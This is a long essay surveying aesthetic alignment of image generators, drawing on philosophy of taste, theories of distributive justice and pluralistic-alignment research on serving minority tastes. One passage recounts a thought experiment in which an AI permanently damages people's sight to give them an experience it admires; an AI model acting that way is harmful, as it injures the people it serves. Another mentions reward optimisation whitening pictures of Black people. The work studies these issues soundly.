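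A person who loves a novel hopes that others will love it too, but Nehamas says these others form a community much smaller than society. He adds that "no one would want the whole world to like the same things". People develop their own style from what they love and why they love it, and they couldn't become individuals in this way if everyone loved the same things. caa.reviews quotes a later book in which he says that universal agreement would "mark the end of aesthetics".

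This argument supports variety, but a varied population can still include some bad taste. Nehamas concedes that pursuing beauty can turn a person into someone they wouldn't have wanted to be, and that they may no longer be able to see that this has happened.

Researchers usually discuss aligning AI with human values in moral terms. In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, Helliwell (2024) argues that the problem also covers aesthetic values, and that people shouldn't want AI to align fully with those. She presents this as support for the philosopher Martin Peterson's moderate view that AI should align with some human values but not all.

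In *The Art of Misalignment*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Helliwell explains how aesthetic misalignment could arise. Some image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, while people do the reverse. A system might also infer from people's liking for landscapes with trees that they like green things. Some misalignment could be worth having, though, because people often fail to recognise new kinds of art, as they did with Van Gogh. A system that gave people only what they already wanted might never produce anything like his paintings.

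One interviewer suggested that such art may satisfy values people already hold, in which case full alignment would do no harm. Helliwell replied that a system couldn't learn values that people aren't yet aware of. She also limited her argument with a thought experiment in which an AI admires restaurants where people dine in the dark and permanently damages people's sight to give them a similar experience.

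Helliwell is also interested in the mistakes that image generators make. *The Aesthetics of AI Art* treats weirdness as central to the appeal of AI art, and in the interview she describes artists who deliberately push generators towards it. A few people apparently like even extra fingers. None of this justifies overriding a user's request, but Helliwell's argument gives developers a reason to let a generator surprise people, whereas tuning it towards one popular look gives most people more of what they already like.

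### Why people judge for themselves

It seems wrong to adopt experts' judgements about art the way people adopt their doctors' judgements, even if the experts are usually right. Nguyen asks why in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*. He imagines a man called Brandon who visits museums only with an audio guide. Brandon looks at the details it mentions and accepts its judgement of each painting once he can see those details for himself. He has seen every painting and his opinions may all be correct, but he never decides what to look at or works out his own interpretation.

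Nguyen argues that the value of appreciating art lies mainly in the activity. People aim at correct judgements because doing so makes them look closely, much as a climber who wants to relax still tries to reach the top. Adopting an expert's judgement skips that activity, like taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon. Experts can still suggest what deserves attention. In *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023), he adds that expert testimony about art is usable, but that people avoid relying on it because of a social norm.

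A critic could reply that appreciating a painting includes seeing correctly what is good about it, so correctness matters in itself and the comparison with games is unnecessary. On either account, Brandon is missing something. A generator that produces only what experts would choose puts its users in a similar position, because it gives them little to compare. But Nguyen is writing about appreciation, so his argument may not apply to the many people who just need a picture for a slide.

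### Could annotators or voters be Hume's judges?

Trained artists have the practice and the experience of comparing works that Hume expected of judges, but whether they can judge as he wanted also depends on the task. Hume warned of the "flutter or hurry of thought" at a first encounter, and of florid beauty that pleases at first but soon palls. Annotators who see a pair of pictures only once can't know which one they would tire of, so this setup probably favours glossy pictures. Hume also wanted judges to consider a work's purpose and audience, which is difficult if the developer has removed the user's style words from the prompt.

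Screening applicants against a consensus of artists measures agreement, not delicacy. Hume's wine tasters would probably have failed such a test, because they disagreed with the company and with each other, and both were right. The developer could get closer to Hume's idea by making a small change to a picture, such as moving one shadow slightly, and checking whether applicants notice. This would find perceptive people without requiring them to like the same things. If these people still disagreed because of temperament, the developer could not use Hume's theory to decide which picture to record as better.

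A majority of ordinary voters is even further from Hume's ideal, since he thought most people lack at least one of the traits. The best case for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If there is a correct answer and each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of finding it, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

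Votes should therefore work well for obvious technical faults but could work badly for subtle qualities that most people miss, in which case adding more voters would make the result worse. If the choice depends on temperament, there is no correct answer, and the vote only shows which temperament is more common. Kant would also object that counting how many people like a picture can't show whether they should.

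### From better taste to the right to impose it

Suppose a panel of judges could reliably choose the better of two pictures. A developer might then argue as follows:

1. Some pictures are better than others, whatever a particular user prefers.
2. The panel can tell which ones are better.
3. Therefore, the generator should give users what the panel would choose.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about pictures and judges, while the conclusion is about how to treat users. A doctor may know better than a patient which treatment works, but still needs the patient's consent. Hume thought that people who preferred Bunyan to Addison had bad taste, but his essay doesn't suggest that booksellers should give them Addison instead.

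The premise that users would benefit might fill the gap. Hume says that delicate taste is the source of the finest enjoyments, and that many people can relish a fine stroke once someone points it out to them. This is a reason to acquire better taste, but a user who hasn't acquired it may get little from the better picture. Acquiring it can also leave someone with fewer things to enjoy. Nguyen says this happened to him when a friend introduced him to more subtle food and the burgers and fish sticks in his small town lost their appeal, although he believes his aesthetic life had improved in important ways.

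To test whether users benefit, researchers could give people some pictures that the panel chose and some that they chose themselves, without saying which were which, and ask several weeks later which ones they wanted to keep. If people came to prefer the panel's choices, that would be some evidence of a benefit. The researchers would also need to check results separately for people with minority tastes, because an average could hide their losses.

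A developer isn't entitled to impose even a real benefit on someone who has asked for something else. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, Guo and colleagues object that tuning generators to a general standard puts developers' values first and compromises users' autonomy. Users could consent by choosing to rely on the panel, as people do when they hire an interior designer for the designer's better judgment.

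A tool's purpose might also justify a standard that some of its users dislike. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. A program that teaches composition might reasonably correct its users' taste. Such an agreement seems less likely to let a general-purpose image generator do the same, since people mostly use one to get the picture they want.

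When a user has given no sign of their taste, the panel's choice might still be a sensible guess, but the developer would be using it only to predict what the user will like.

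## What is owed to people with minority tastes?

A developer who can't dismiss a minority taste as a mistake still has to decide how much to do for the people who hold it. An election must produce one result for all voters, so some of them lose. An image generator makes a new picture for each request, and giving one user a woodcut takes nothing from another user who wants gloss. Users' interests conflict only over the things they share:

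- the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it can draw
- the shared default
- the training budget, meaning the money, computing time and human judgements that go into the model
- the evaluation that tells developers whether a new version is an improvement

### Average satisfaction and the worst-served users

Suppose a developer must choose one default look for all users. The majority look is worth 0.9 to 80% of them and 0.2 to the other 20%. A minority look is worth 0.2 to the 80% and 0.9 to the 20%, and a compromise is worth 0.6 to everyone.

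| Default | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority look | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Minority look | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Coin toss between the majority and minority looks | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The majority look gives the highest average satisfaction. The compromise is best under the max-min principle, which ranks options by how well the worst-served group does. Moving from the majority look to the compromise lowers satisfaction by 0.3 for each member of the majority and raises it by 0.4 for each member of the minority, so average satisfaction rises only if the minority makes up more than 43% of users. Under max-min, the move is worthwhile even if the minority is one person in a million, which is hard to defend to everyone else.

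Nash welfare, which scores an output by multiplying people's satisfactions together, falls between these principles. Halpern and colleagues compare an output worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but with two people the products are 4 and 3, so the output that treats people alike scores higher. In the example above, the majority look still scores higher than the compromise, but the compromise would score higher if the minority grew beyond 27%.

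*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that covers all three principles. Apart from a constant, the formula adds up *u*^ρ / ρ over all users, where *u* is how well the system serves a user and a lower ρ gives more weight to users who are badly served. Setting ρ to 1 gives the average. At 0, a logarithm replaces the fraction and the result is Nash welfare, while very negative values approach max-min. In the example, the compromise scores higher than the majority look when ρ is below about −0.5. The developer still has to decide which ρ is fair and assume that a score of 0.9 means the same for every user.

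Evaluations involve the same choice. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish between averaging over all observations, averaging over equally weighted groups, and reporting the worst group's score. The majority look scores 0.76, 0.55 and 0.2 on these measures, and the compromise scores 0.6 on all of them.

### Four pictures instead of one

Some services return a grid of four pictures for each prompt. If three have the majority look and one the minority look, and users keep only their favourite, everyone gets 0.9. None of the single defaults does as well on any of these principles. The grid does less for users who need all four pictures. If all four count equally, the majority gets 0.725 and the minority 0.375.

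Giving up one place also makes the majority slightly worse off, because pictures with the same look vary in quality and the best of four tends to be better than the best of three. If this variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, each majority user loses about 0.009 on average, while each minority user gains about 0.65. Average satisfaction rises unless the minority is smaller than about 1.4% of users. But there may be dozens of tastes of roughly that size, and a grid of four can't show them all.

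### Shares of the training budget

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) defines proportionality as giving each group a set share of the overall benefit. The 20% minority receives about 5% of the total satisfaction (0.04 of 0.76) under the majority look and 20% under the compromise.

Votes on single pairs of pictures can't show whether people want benefits spread in this way. The paper gives an example in which a program gives a good to one of two people and later has a second good to give. Someone who wants each person to get one can't express this by saying who should get just one of the goods, because the fair choice for each depends on the other. Similarly, a vote on one pair of cottage pictures doesn't show how often woodcut lovers should get woodcuts across a hundred prompts.

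Developers can apply proportionality more easily to effort, for instance by spending 20% of their annotators' time on looks that 20% of users prefer. This may still be too little. Suppose a model learns each look separately, and its error falls with the square root of the number of labels, as the error of an average does. Minimising the average user's error would then mean giving the 20% group about 28% of the labels, and making the two groups' errors equal would mean giving it half.

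Equal shares for every taste have a different problem, which is that they depend on how the tastes are divided. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence, although nobody's opinion has changed. For example, a developer who lists woodcuts and linocuts separately would give prints two shares instead of one. Proportional shares avoid this problem because dividing a taste more finely doesn't change its total share.

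Ding and colleagues studied how to allocate a limited amount of human feedback when an AI model guesses everyone's remaining preferences. They proved that maximising average accuracy can leave one group very badly represented, even when there is enough feedback to meet every group's needs. They also ran tests on synthetic users with preferences about text, giving extra weight to a randomly chosen 10% and to those whose preferences the AI guessed poorly. Using true labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in average accuracy between training on AI guesses alone and training on true labels alone. The result suggests that attending to poorly served users needn't ruin average accuracy, though real preferences about pictures may be harder to guess.

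### Three kinds of pluralism

Much recent work on serving people who disagree starts from definitions that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They wrote about language models but say the definitions extend to other systems.

A model has **Overton pluralism**, named after the political term for the range of acceptable ideas, if it presents every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A paragraph can set out several opinions, but a picture that blends several styles is a compromise, so an image model would need to show a grid of pictures in different styles. Because the grid has limited space, the developer must decide how many people have to like a style before it is included. With opinions, a cutoff helps to prevent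 false balance between strong and weak views. This is hardly a danger with styles, because showing a woodcut beside a glossy picture misleads nobody.

**Steerable pluralism** means a model faithfully follows a perspective or attribute that someone specifies. For images, this could be a named style, a sample picture or a description of the user's taste. Guo and colleagues' requests for unattractive pictures tested this ability, which DanceFlux largely lacked. Steering needs no cutoff and can serve a taste that only one person holds. But if only half of the minority know how to ask for their look, the group's average in the example is 0.55, so the default still matters. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad attributes can produce stereotypes. A generator told to please "Japanese viewers" would probably produce them, since people within a country differ so much in taste.

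**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. In the example, 80% of the pictures would have the majority look and 20% the minority look, whoever was asking. Members of the majority would get 0.76 on average and members of the minority 0.34. The overall average would fall from 0.76 to 0.68, because many people would get a look meant for someone else. A minority user shown a grid of four independent pictures would find none in their preferred look 41% of the time.

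Sorensen and colleagues mainly recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations, such as testing a survey before running it. An image service usually has a different purpose. A user who likes woodcuts wants a woodcut every time, not one time in five. Matching how common each taste is makes sense mainly when the service knows nothing about the user and returns one picture at a time.

### What matching a population leaves undecided

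Sorensen and colleagues asked whose distribution a general-purpose model should match. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, expand the question. The population could be everyone who uses the system, a local community, experts in the field or people whom society has marginalised. Matching an image generator to its current users could reinforce its default look, because people who dislike that look are more likely to leave.

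Ratto and colleagues also object that existing distributions reflect inequality, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that mirroring them may amplify social biases. For instance, if most people pictured a surgeon as a man, a generator that matched them would mostly draw male surgeons. Distributions also change over time, and a popular generator could cause some of the change, because people tend to grow to like what they see often.

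As a remedy, Ratto and colleagues suggest weighting contributions by expertise, fairness or social role as well as by numbers, and showing users which groups contributed to an output. They acknowledge that choosing the weights is a policy decision. In matters of taste, giving expertise extra weight would bring back the panel of trained judges and the question of whether a developer may impose the panel's verdict.

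Wu and Bodhwani show that a model can match a population's choices perfectly overall and still make large errors about the groups within it. In their example, two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps these rates still produces A half the time overall, as the population does, but is badly wrong about both groups. An image service that guessed tastes from users' backgrounds could make this mistake and still pass an overall check.

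In their other example, a population splits 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, while a model produces them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The total error is only 0.1 by a standard measure, but the model never produces the answer that one person in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting separately how a model treats rare answers. They also distinguish learning what people prefer from deciding how to act on it. Knowing that 20% of users like grain doesn't settle whether the default should be grainy for everyone, for a fifth of requests or for nobody.

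### Are minority tastes expensive tastes?

A developer might reply that unusual tastes cost more to serve and that other users shouldn't have to pay. Philosophers have debated a similar question about "expensive tastes", which take more resources than usual to satisfy. The debate began with *What Is Equality?* (1981), in which Dworkin imagines a father dividing his wealth among his children, one of them a playboy with expensive tastes. Making the children equally satisfied would mean giving the playboy more. Dworkin rejects this and argues that people should have equal resources, not equal satisfaction.

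People can have equal resources without having identical ones. According to Pomona College's teaching notes, Dworkin would auction the available resources so that everyone ends up with a bundle they like at least as much as anyone else's. Giving every user the same glossy default resembles handing out identical bundles. Giving each user an equal share of effort to direct towards their own taste would be closer to Dworkin's idea. He also argues that equal enjoyment is the wrong target because people attach different importance to enjoyment. Pictures, for example, matter far more to an illustrator than to someone decorating a slide.

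Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, thinks Dworkin draws the line in the wrong place. He thinks equality should remove the effects of exploitation and of brute luck, which is bad luck that doesn't come from an avoidable gamble. In his view, someone who shops for food at Fortnum & Mason, a luxury London shop, because they can't be bothered to walk to a cheaper market has no claim on others. But someone with an unchosen expensive taste is unlucky, and Cohen objects that Dworkin's theory penalises them for it.

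The philosopher Thomas Scanlon doubted that choice is what matters. As Cohen reports the argument, expensive tastes lack a claim because they are peripheral or idiosyncratic, and a chosen taste is one the person might easily not have had. On that view, a preference for grainy images might have little claim even if the person didn't choose it. Cohen defended the emphasis on choice but amended his proposal in response.

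Knight (2009) explains in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* that Cohen later changed his mind about some chosen tastes. He came to support compensation for expensive tastes that rest on a judgement of value, because he thought it unreasonable to expect people not to develop them. A user who learned to love woodcuts by studying printmaking might qualify. According to *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes*, Dworkin replied that his critics' position either reduces to equal welfare or depends on a faulty idea of luck.

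A model that can draw both woodcuts and glossy pictures uses about as much computing for one as for the other, whereas a rare wine costs more by the bottle. The extra cost of serving a minority taste in images comes mostly from training, and it is high per person only because few people share the taste. How many others share someone's taste is largely a matter of luck, so Cohen's principle gives these users a fairly strong claim. A follower of Dworkin could answer that everyone has to live with prices that depend on what other people want, though this disagreement matters less as the extra cost falls.

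### Small groups and fixed costs

In *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), the economist Joel Waldfogel explains why small groups often can't get the products they want. If a product has high fixed costs, a company will make it only if enough people want it. When tastes also differ sharply between groups, a larger majority doesn't help the minority, because it attracts products that suit the majority's tastes. Waldfogel's main evidence came from American radio, where Black and white listeners mostly preferred different stations. Black people listened more in cities with larger Black populations, but a larger white population didn't increase their listening.

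Suppose a generator tuned to a particular taste costs $50,000 to make, and each user who wants it brings in $5. The company needs 10,000 users to break even. If fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) cuts the cost to $500, the company needs only 100. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn from a handful of a person's preferences and adapt a shared model to that person by adding a small set of weights. If adaptation were cheap enough, almost any group would be big enough to cover the cost, which would largely remove Waldfogel's obstacle.

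Other fixed costs may fall more slowly. Someone must notice that a small group is dissatisfied, collect its judgements, and test the result with people who share the taste, and may have to repeat this work when a new base model replaces the old one. If filtering has removed nearly all the abstract paintings from the base model's training data, a small adjustment may not be enough to teach the model to make them. The people whose taste the base model handles worst may therefore depend most on the developer, which is a reason to keep training data varied even when the default remains conventional.

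*The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a model tuned to a community's own criteria. Participants compared pairs of images on several criteria and could give a neutral answer. Researchers then tuned Stable Diffusion XL on the results with direct preference optimisation, which required them to reduce the answers for each pair to one label. The tuned model can therefore fail to serve members with unusual tastes, just as the general model failed to serve the community. The project treats neutral judgements as a possible reason to discuss further or revise the criteria, not as something that training should eliminate.

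### Minority tastes and disadvantaged groups

A wealthy collector of severe black-and-white photographs has a minority taste without being disadvantaged, and many people in disadvantaged groups like the glossy default. The collector can ask a developer to give their taste the same consideration as anyone else's. People whom a generator demeans or leaves out have a complaint about discrimination, which is just as strong if most users like the pictures. In one case, raising a reward model's score turned most pictures of Black people into ones that a classifier labelled White, which was a fault whatever style anyone preferred.

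A sincere taste may have no claim to be served if serving it harms others. Cohen accepts John Rawls's argument that the pleasure people take in discriminating against others shouldn't count when deciding what is just. People who enjoy racist caricatures are therefore not an underserved minority. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a dataset for learning diverse preferences, likewise doesn't recommend that systems follow every preference. This leaves open who decides which pictures are harmful.

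Rastogi, Teh and colleagues collected evidence on this in a dataset called DIVE, described in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025). They chose 1,000 pairs of a prompt and its generated image from a collection that people had submitted as unsafe. Of these, 450 concerned bias, 300 were sexually explicit and 250 were violent. The main analysis used 637 raters, spread almost evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale for how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

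Agreement among raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. Rastogi and colleagues had favoured pairs that divided earlier raters, so ordinary pictures would probably produce more agreement. There were modest differences between groups. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. When raters judged the harm to others, the figures for race and gender fell to 0.53 and 0.52.

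Combining ethnicity with age revealed more. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was about 1.4 for the youngest Black raters and 1.3 for Black raters aged 28 to 43, compared with 1.04 for the youngest raters as a whole. It was close to 1 for most other groups, so ethnicity and age are still a poor guide to what any one person will find harmful.

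Small differences can still change decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety checks in which five raters score each image and the average decides whether it is safe. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs, out of 450, that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. Existing checks by trained raters and by software also missed more of the harm that these diverse raters saw in bias pairs than in explicit ones. A small AI model asked to rate images as a member of each group was a poor substitute, because its scores correlated with the group's at only about 0.23.

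If a group makes up 10% of the pool of raters, a random panel of five will include none of its members 59% of the time, and a single member can easily be outvoted. A developer could handle some of the disagreement among raters as it handles taste, by letting each user hide images that upset only the person looking at them. That doesn't work for a demeaning caricature, which can spread and affect people who never use the generator, so the developer has to set one rule for everyone.

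## How can one model serve several tastes without knowing its users?

An image service often knows nothing about the person typing the prompt, who may be new, logged out or unwilling to share personal data. Methods that learn from a person's own ratings can't be used in these cases, but the developer can still train on several scores instead of one, keep the generator's output varied, give users controls, or publish several models and let people choose. Much of the evidence for these alternatives comes from language models.

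### Tuning for the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single score with one score for each group of annotators. Annotators don't have to say which group they belong to, but the developer needs to know which choices came from the same person. The training program starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. In each round of preference tuning, the program finds the group with the lowest score for the current outputs and tunes the generative model to raise that group's score.

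Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on language models, with GPT-4 playing annotators who had different preferences. A single reward model trained on two groups of equal size predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The grouping method sorted all the annotators correctly after four rounds.

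Judged by the minority's preferences, the max-min model beat the untuned model in 60% of comparisons, while a model tuned on the ten-to-one score beat it in 45%. But the max-min model's scores seem to have come from equally large groups, so the fairer comparison is with a model tuned on a single score from equally large groups, which won 52%. The test used only 50 prompts, so the remaining eight-point gap could be chance.

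A small group also provides little data for its own score. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority poorly when the minority made up less than about 20% of the annotators. In the paper's alternative, the reward models share a layer that learns common features from everyone's choices, and each group has its own small set of weights on those features. For pictures, the shared layer could learn to detect grain from everyone's votes, and a few votes from the minority could then show that its members like grain.

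Mukherjee and colleagues give a proof that the error in a group's score falls with the square root of the total number of comparisons, not just the group's own. If a 1% minority provides 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its error bound is about ten times smaller than if only its own comparisons counted. The real gain is probably smaller, because the same bound, taken literally, would apply to a group that had provided a single comparison. That can't be right, since other people's choices don't show how much such a group cares about each feature.

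The table shows the minority's average satisfaction (higher is better) in two tests with small language models. Formulas, not people, determined what each group liked.

| Minority share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Maths answers, MaxMin | Maths answers, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
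| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped at every minority size in the film-review test, where both groups liked short texts and the minority also wanted positive ones. In the maths test, where the majority mostly wanted brief answers and the minority mostly wanted long explanations, separate scores worked better once the minority reached 15%. Perhaps the minority then had enough data of its own and gained little from sharing with people who wanted the opposite.

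Max-min tuning also requires comparing scores between groups, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't support. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores doesn't change the choices the model predicts for that group, but it could stop the group from ever counting as the worst served. Developers would need to measure scores from a common starting point, such as each group's average score for the untuned generator's pictures.

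Tastes in images may also be harder to reconcile than tastes in these texts, since a review can be both short and positive but a picture can't be both polished and grainy. The tuned generator would have to compromise between the two looks or alternate between them, and alternating would give each user the wrong look some of the time.

### Letting versions of a generator compete

A single score can't represent group preferences that run in a circle. Suppose three equally large groups rank three styles of picture. The first prefers polished to grainy to flat, the second grainy to flat to polished, and the third flat to polished to grainy. Two of the three groups then prefer polished to grainy, two prefer grainy to flat, and two prefer flat to polished. Nash learning would produce each style a third of the time, because no other mix would beat this one in a vote.

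*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to diffusion models. The current generator makes eight pictures for a prompt, automatic scorers rank them, and training makes the top-ranked picture more likely and the bottom-ranked one less likely. These changes are measured against a blend of the original generator and the current generator's previous version. Using only the original gives ordinary DPO on newly made pictures, while using only the previous version lets the generator drift. An even blend gave the best overall results in a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

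Hu and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion XL and compared it with the untuned model on three sets of prompts. The tuned model won about 77% of comparisons on each set, while DPO on newly made pictures won 72% to 75%. But the same five automatic scorers picked the training pictures and judged the results, so the test doesn't show whether people would agree.

The experiment also doesn't test whether Nash learning helps minorities. Its five automatic scorers included PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor, all of which were trained on pooled human judgements. Hu and colleagues averaged the scorers' rankings, which amounts to a Borda count.

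Using real people's votes might not help either. If 60% of people always choose a polished picture over any alternative, a generator that makes only polished pictures wins every majority vote. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, Nash learning would give the other 40% nothing. It divides the output between several looks only when no single look beats all the others.

### Scoring disagreement as well as liking

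A reward model can predict a range of scores for each picture instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this for language models, under the name distributional preference learning. In one version, the reward model predicts an average and a spread. If picture A has average *a* and spread *s*, and picture B has average *b* and spread *t*, then

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((*a* − *b*) / √(*s*² + *t*²)),

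where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

A developer can detect wide disagreement about a picture even from anonymous votes, because divisive pictures beat better ones and lose to worse ones more often than mild pictures do. Suppose a mild picture and a divisive one both have an average score of 0, with spreads of 0.5 and 2. Against a better picture with an average of 2 and a spread of 0.5, the mild picture wins 0.2% of the time and the divisive one 17%. Against a worse picture with an average of −2 and a spread of 0.5, the mild picture wins 99.8% of the time and the divisive one 83%. But careless voting could produce the same pattern, so the developer would still need repeated judgements from the same people to tell the two apart.

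Recognising that viewers disagree about a picture doesn't settle what to do with it. Suppose a conventional picture has an average score of 1 and a spread of 0.5, while a woodcut has an average of 0.8 and a spread of 2. The conventional picture scores higher at the 10th percentile (0.36 against −1.76), but the woodcut scores higher at the 90th (3.36 against 1.64).

Siththaranjan and colleagues used the low end of the range to make chatbots safer, which makes sense when some people consider an answer harmful. Doing the same for taste would remove the pictures a minority loves. Using the high end would keep them, but it makes sense only if the service shows several pictures at once, because many people would dislike the woodcut.

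### Letting users set the weights

A developer can also keep separate scores for qualities such as detail, colour and composition, and let users decide how much each one counts. Five qualities with five settings each give 3,125 combinations, far too many to train a model for each. The developer can instead train one generator that takes the user's settings as an extra input, or tune one model per quality and average the models' internal weights in the proportions the user wants.

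*Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a 2026 image generator from Krea, a company that makes creative tools. The team averaged versions of the model that specialised in different kinds of image, but this helped less in later stages of training because the improvements began to conflict. Krea's hosted service also offers sliders that change a picture's visual character and a creativity setting that controls how literally the model follows the prompt. Users can adjust the sliders without knowing the name of a style, but that doesn't mean the sliders serve unusual tastes well.

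Separate weights can't express every taste, even when the list includes the right qualities. Someone might like grainy pictures in muted colours and glossy pictures in bright ones, but dislike the other two combinations. Muting the colours would then have to raise the score of a grainy picture and lower the score of a glossy one, which a single weight can't do. Users also can't adjust a quality that the developer didn't think to include.

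### Keeping a batch varied

Users who get several pictures per prompt can choose for themselves, provided the pictures differ. Preference tuning makes the pictures less varied because it favours high-scoring ones, and this effect grows as the penalty for moving away from the original model gets weaker. In the earlier example where the polished picture won 53% of votes, weakening the penalty cut the share of grainy pictures from 47% to 24% and then to 0.3%.

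If the pictures are generated independently, the chance that a batch of four contains at least one grainy picture falls from 92% to 67% and then to 1%. In the last case, a user would need more than 300 pictures on average to get a grainy one, so a slightly larger batch would hardly help.

Variety can also disappear before the image model runs. Many services first use a language model to turn short prompts into detailed descriptions. Lee and colleagues trained Krea 2's version of this tool partly on how well the resulting pictures scored. They warn of diversity collapse, in which such a tool learns "a single safe, high-reward house style".

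To prevent it, Lee and colleagues added a reward for variety. The tool writes several descriptions for a prompt, and the generator makes pictures from them. A vision model called DINOv3 then turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the reward increases as these lists differ more across the set. Variety collapsed when they gradually reduced the reward's weight too far, so they kept the reward active throughout training. They describe the collapse but give no measurements of it.

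A simple calculation suggests why the collapse can be sudden. Suppose a glossy picture scores 1, a woodcut scores 0.8, and the variety reward is a weight *w* times the share of pairs in the batch that differ in look. Four glossy pictures average 1 and get no variety reward. Three glossy pictures and a woodcut average 0.95, and three of the six pairs differ, so the batch scores 0.95 + 0.5*w*. This mixed batch scores higher only if *w* is above 0.1, so just below that value the best batch has no woodcut.

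The pictures may also vary in the wrong way. Four glossy cottages seen from different angles could earn a high reward while offering nothing to someone who likes woodcuts. A developer who already has scores for different groups could instead rate each batch by how much each group likes its favourite picture. Adding a woodcut would then raise the batch's rating, but adding another view of a glossy cottage would not.

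Making a generator faster can also reduce variety. Krea released Krea 2 in two open versions, Turbo and Raw. Turbo makes a picture in 8 steps, while Raw takes 52 at the recommended settings, has had no preference tuning and is more diverse. *krea2 turbo sda*, an add-on for Turbo, uses Raw as a "diversity teacher" in training.

### Publishing models with declared tastes

In 2025, Krea argued against combining people's aesthetic preferences at all. If one user loves high-fashion photography and another likes minimalist drawings, a developer could tune a model well for either person, but Krea expected a model tuned on both users' choices to lean too weakly towards each style to please either of them. It thought varied data from many people does help with anatomy, legible text and following the prompt.

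Krea is probably right that one of these users will be unhappy, but the result doesn't have to be a weak blend. As the example with ideal points on a line showed, the best single picture can also be exactly what the majority wants.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes the model Krea released with this argument as "opinionated" and says it avoids the oversaturated look common in AI images. It also reports that people preferred the model to earlier open ones and liked it about as much as one of the company's closed models. This is good evidence that a distinctive look can be popular. But if most people like the look, the model doesn't show that the same approach would work for a taste few people share.

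Krea 2 lets users add looks themselves. They can train a LoRA, a small set of extra weights for an existing model, on the Raw version and then use it with the faster Turbo version. Krea recommends Raw for training but advises on its model page against using it directly to make pictures. Krea has also published LoRAs for particular looks, such as "dotmatrix" and "darkbrush".

People who don't want to train anything can upload one or more reference pictures to a system that Lee and colleagues designed to copy the style but not the subject. Users can mix several styles and set the strength of each. The system may suit people who recognise a look they like but can't describe it.

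The hosted model still has a default taste. Lee and colleagues trained it on a small set of highly aesthetic images, then on preferences from in-house annotators who knew the model well. They also used preference data from that stage to train its aesthetic reward model. The extra controls let users move away from this default, but the default comes from a small group's judgements.

### When would competition help?

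A user can choose a model with a suitable taste only if somebody makes one. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied when competition between self-interested AI providers leads to good results for users who disagree. In their theory, each provider commits to a system that advances its own aims, and each user then picks the most useful one. The systems supply information for decisions, so the results apply to pictures only by analogy.

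Their main condition concerns the market as a whole. Each provider's aims must divide roughly into a separate part for each user, and for each user, some non-negative weighted sum of those parts across providers must come close to what that user wants. Suppose one provider favours grain and bright colour, and another favours grain and muted colour. Adding these aims cancels the colours and leaves grain, so the condition holds for a user who cares only about grain. If every provider favours gloss, perhaps because they all compete for the same public votes, no such sum gives grain.

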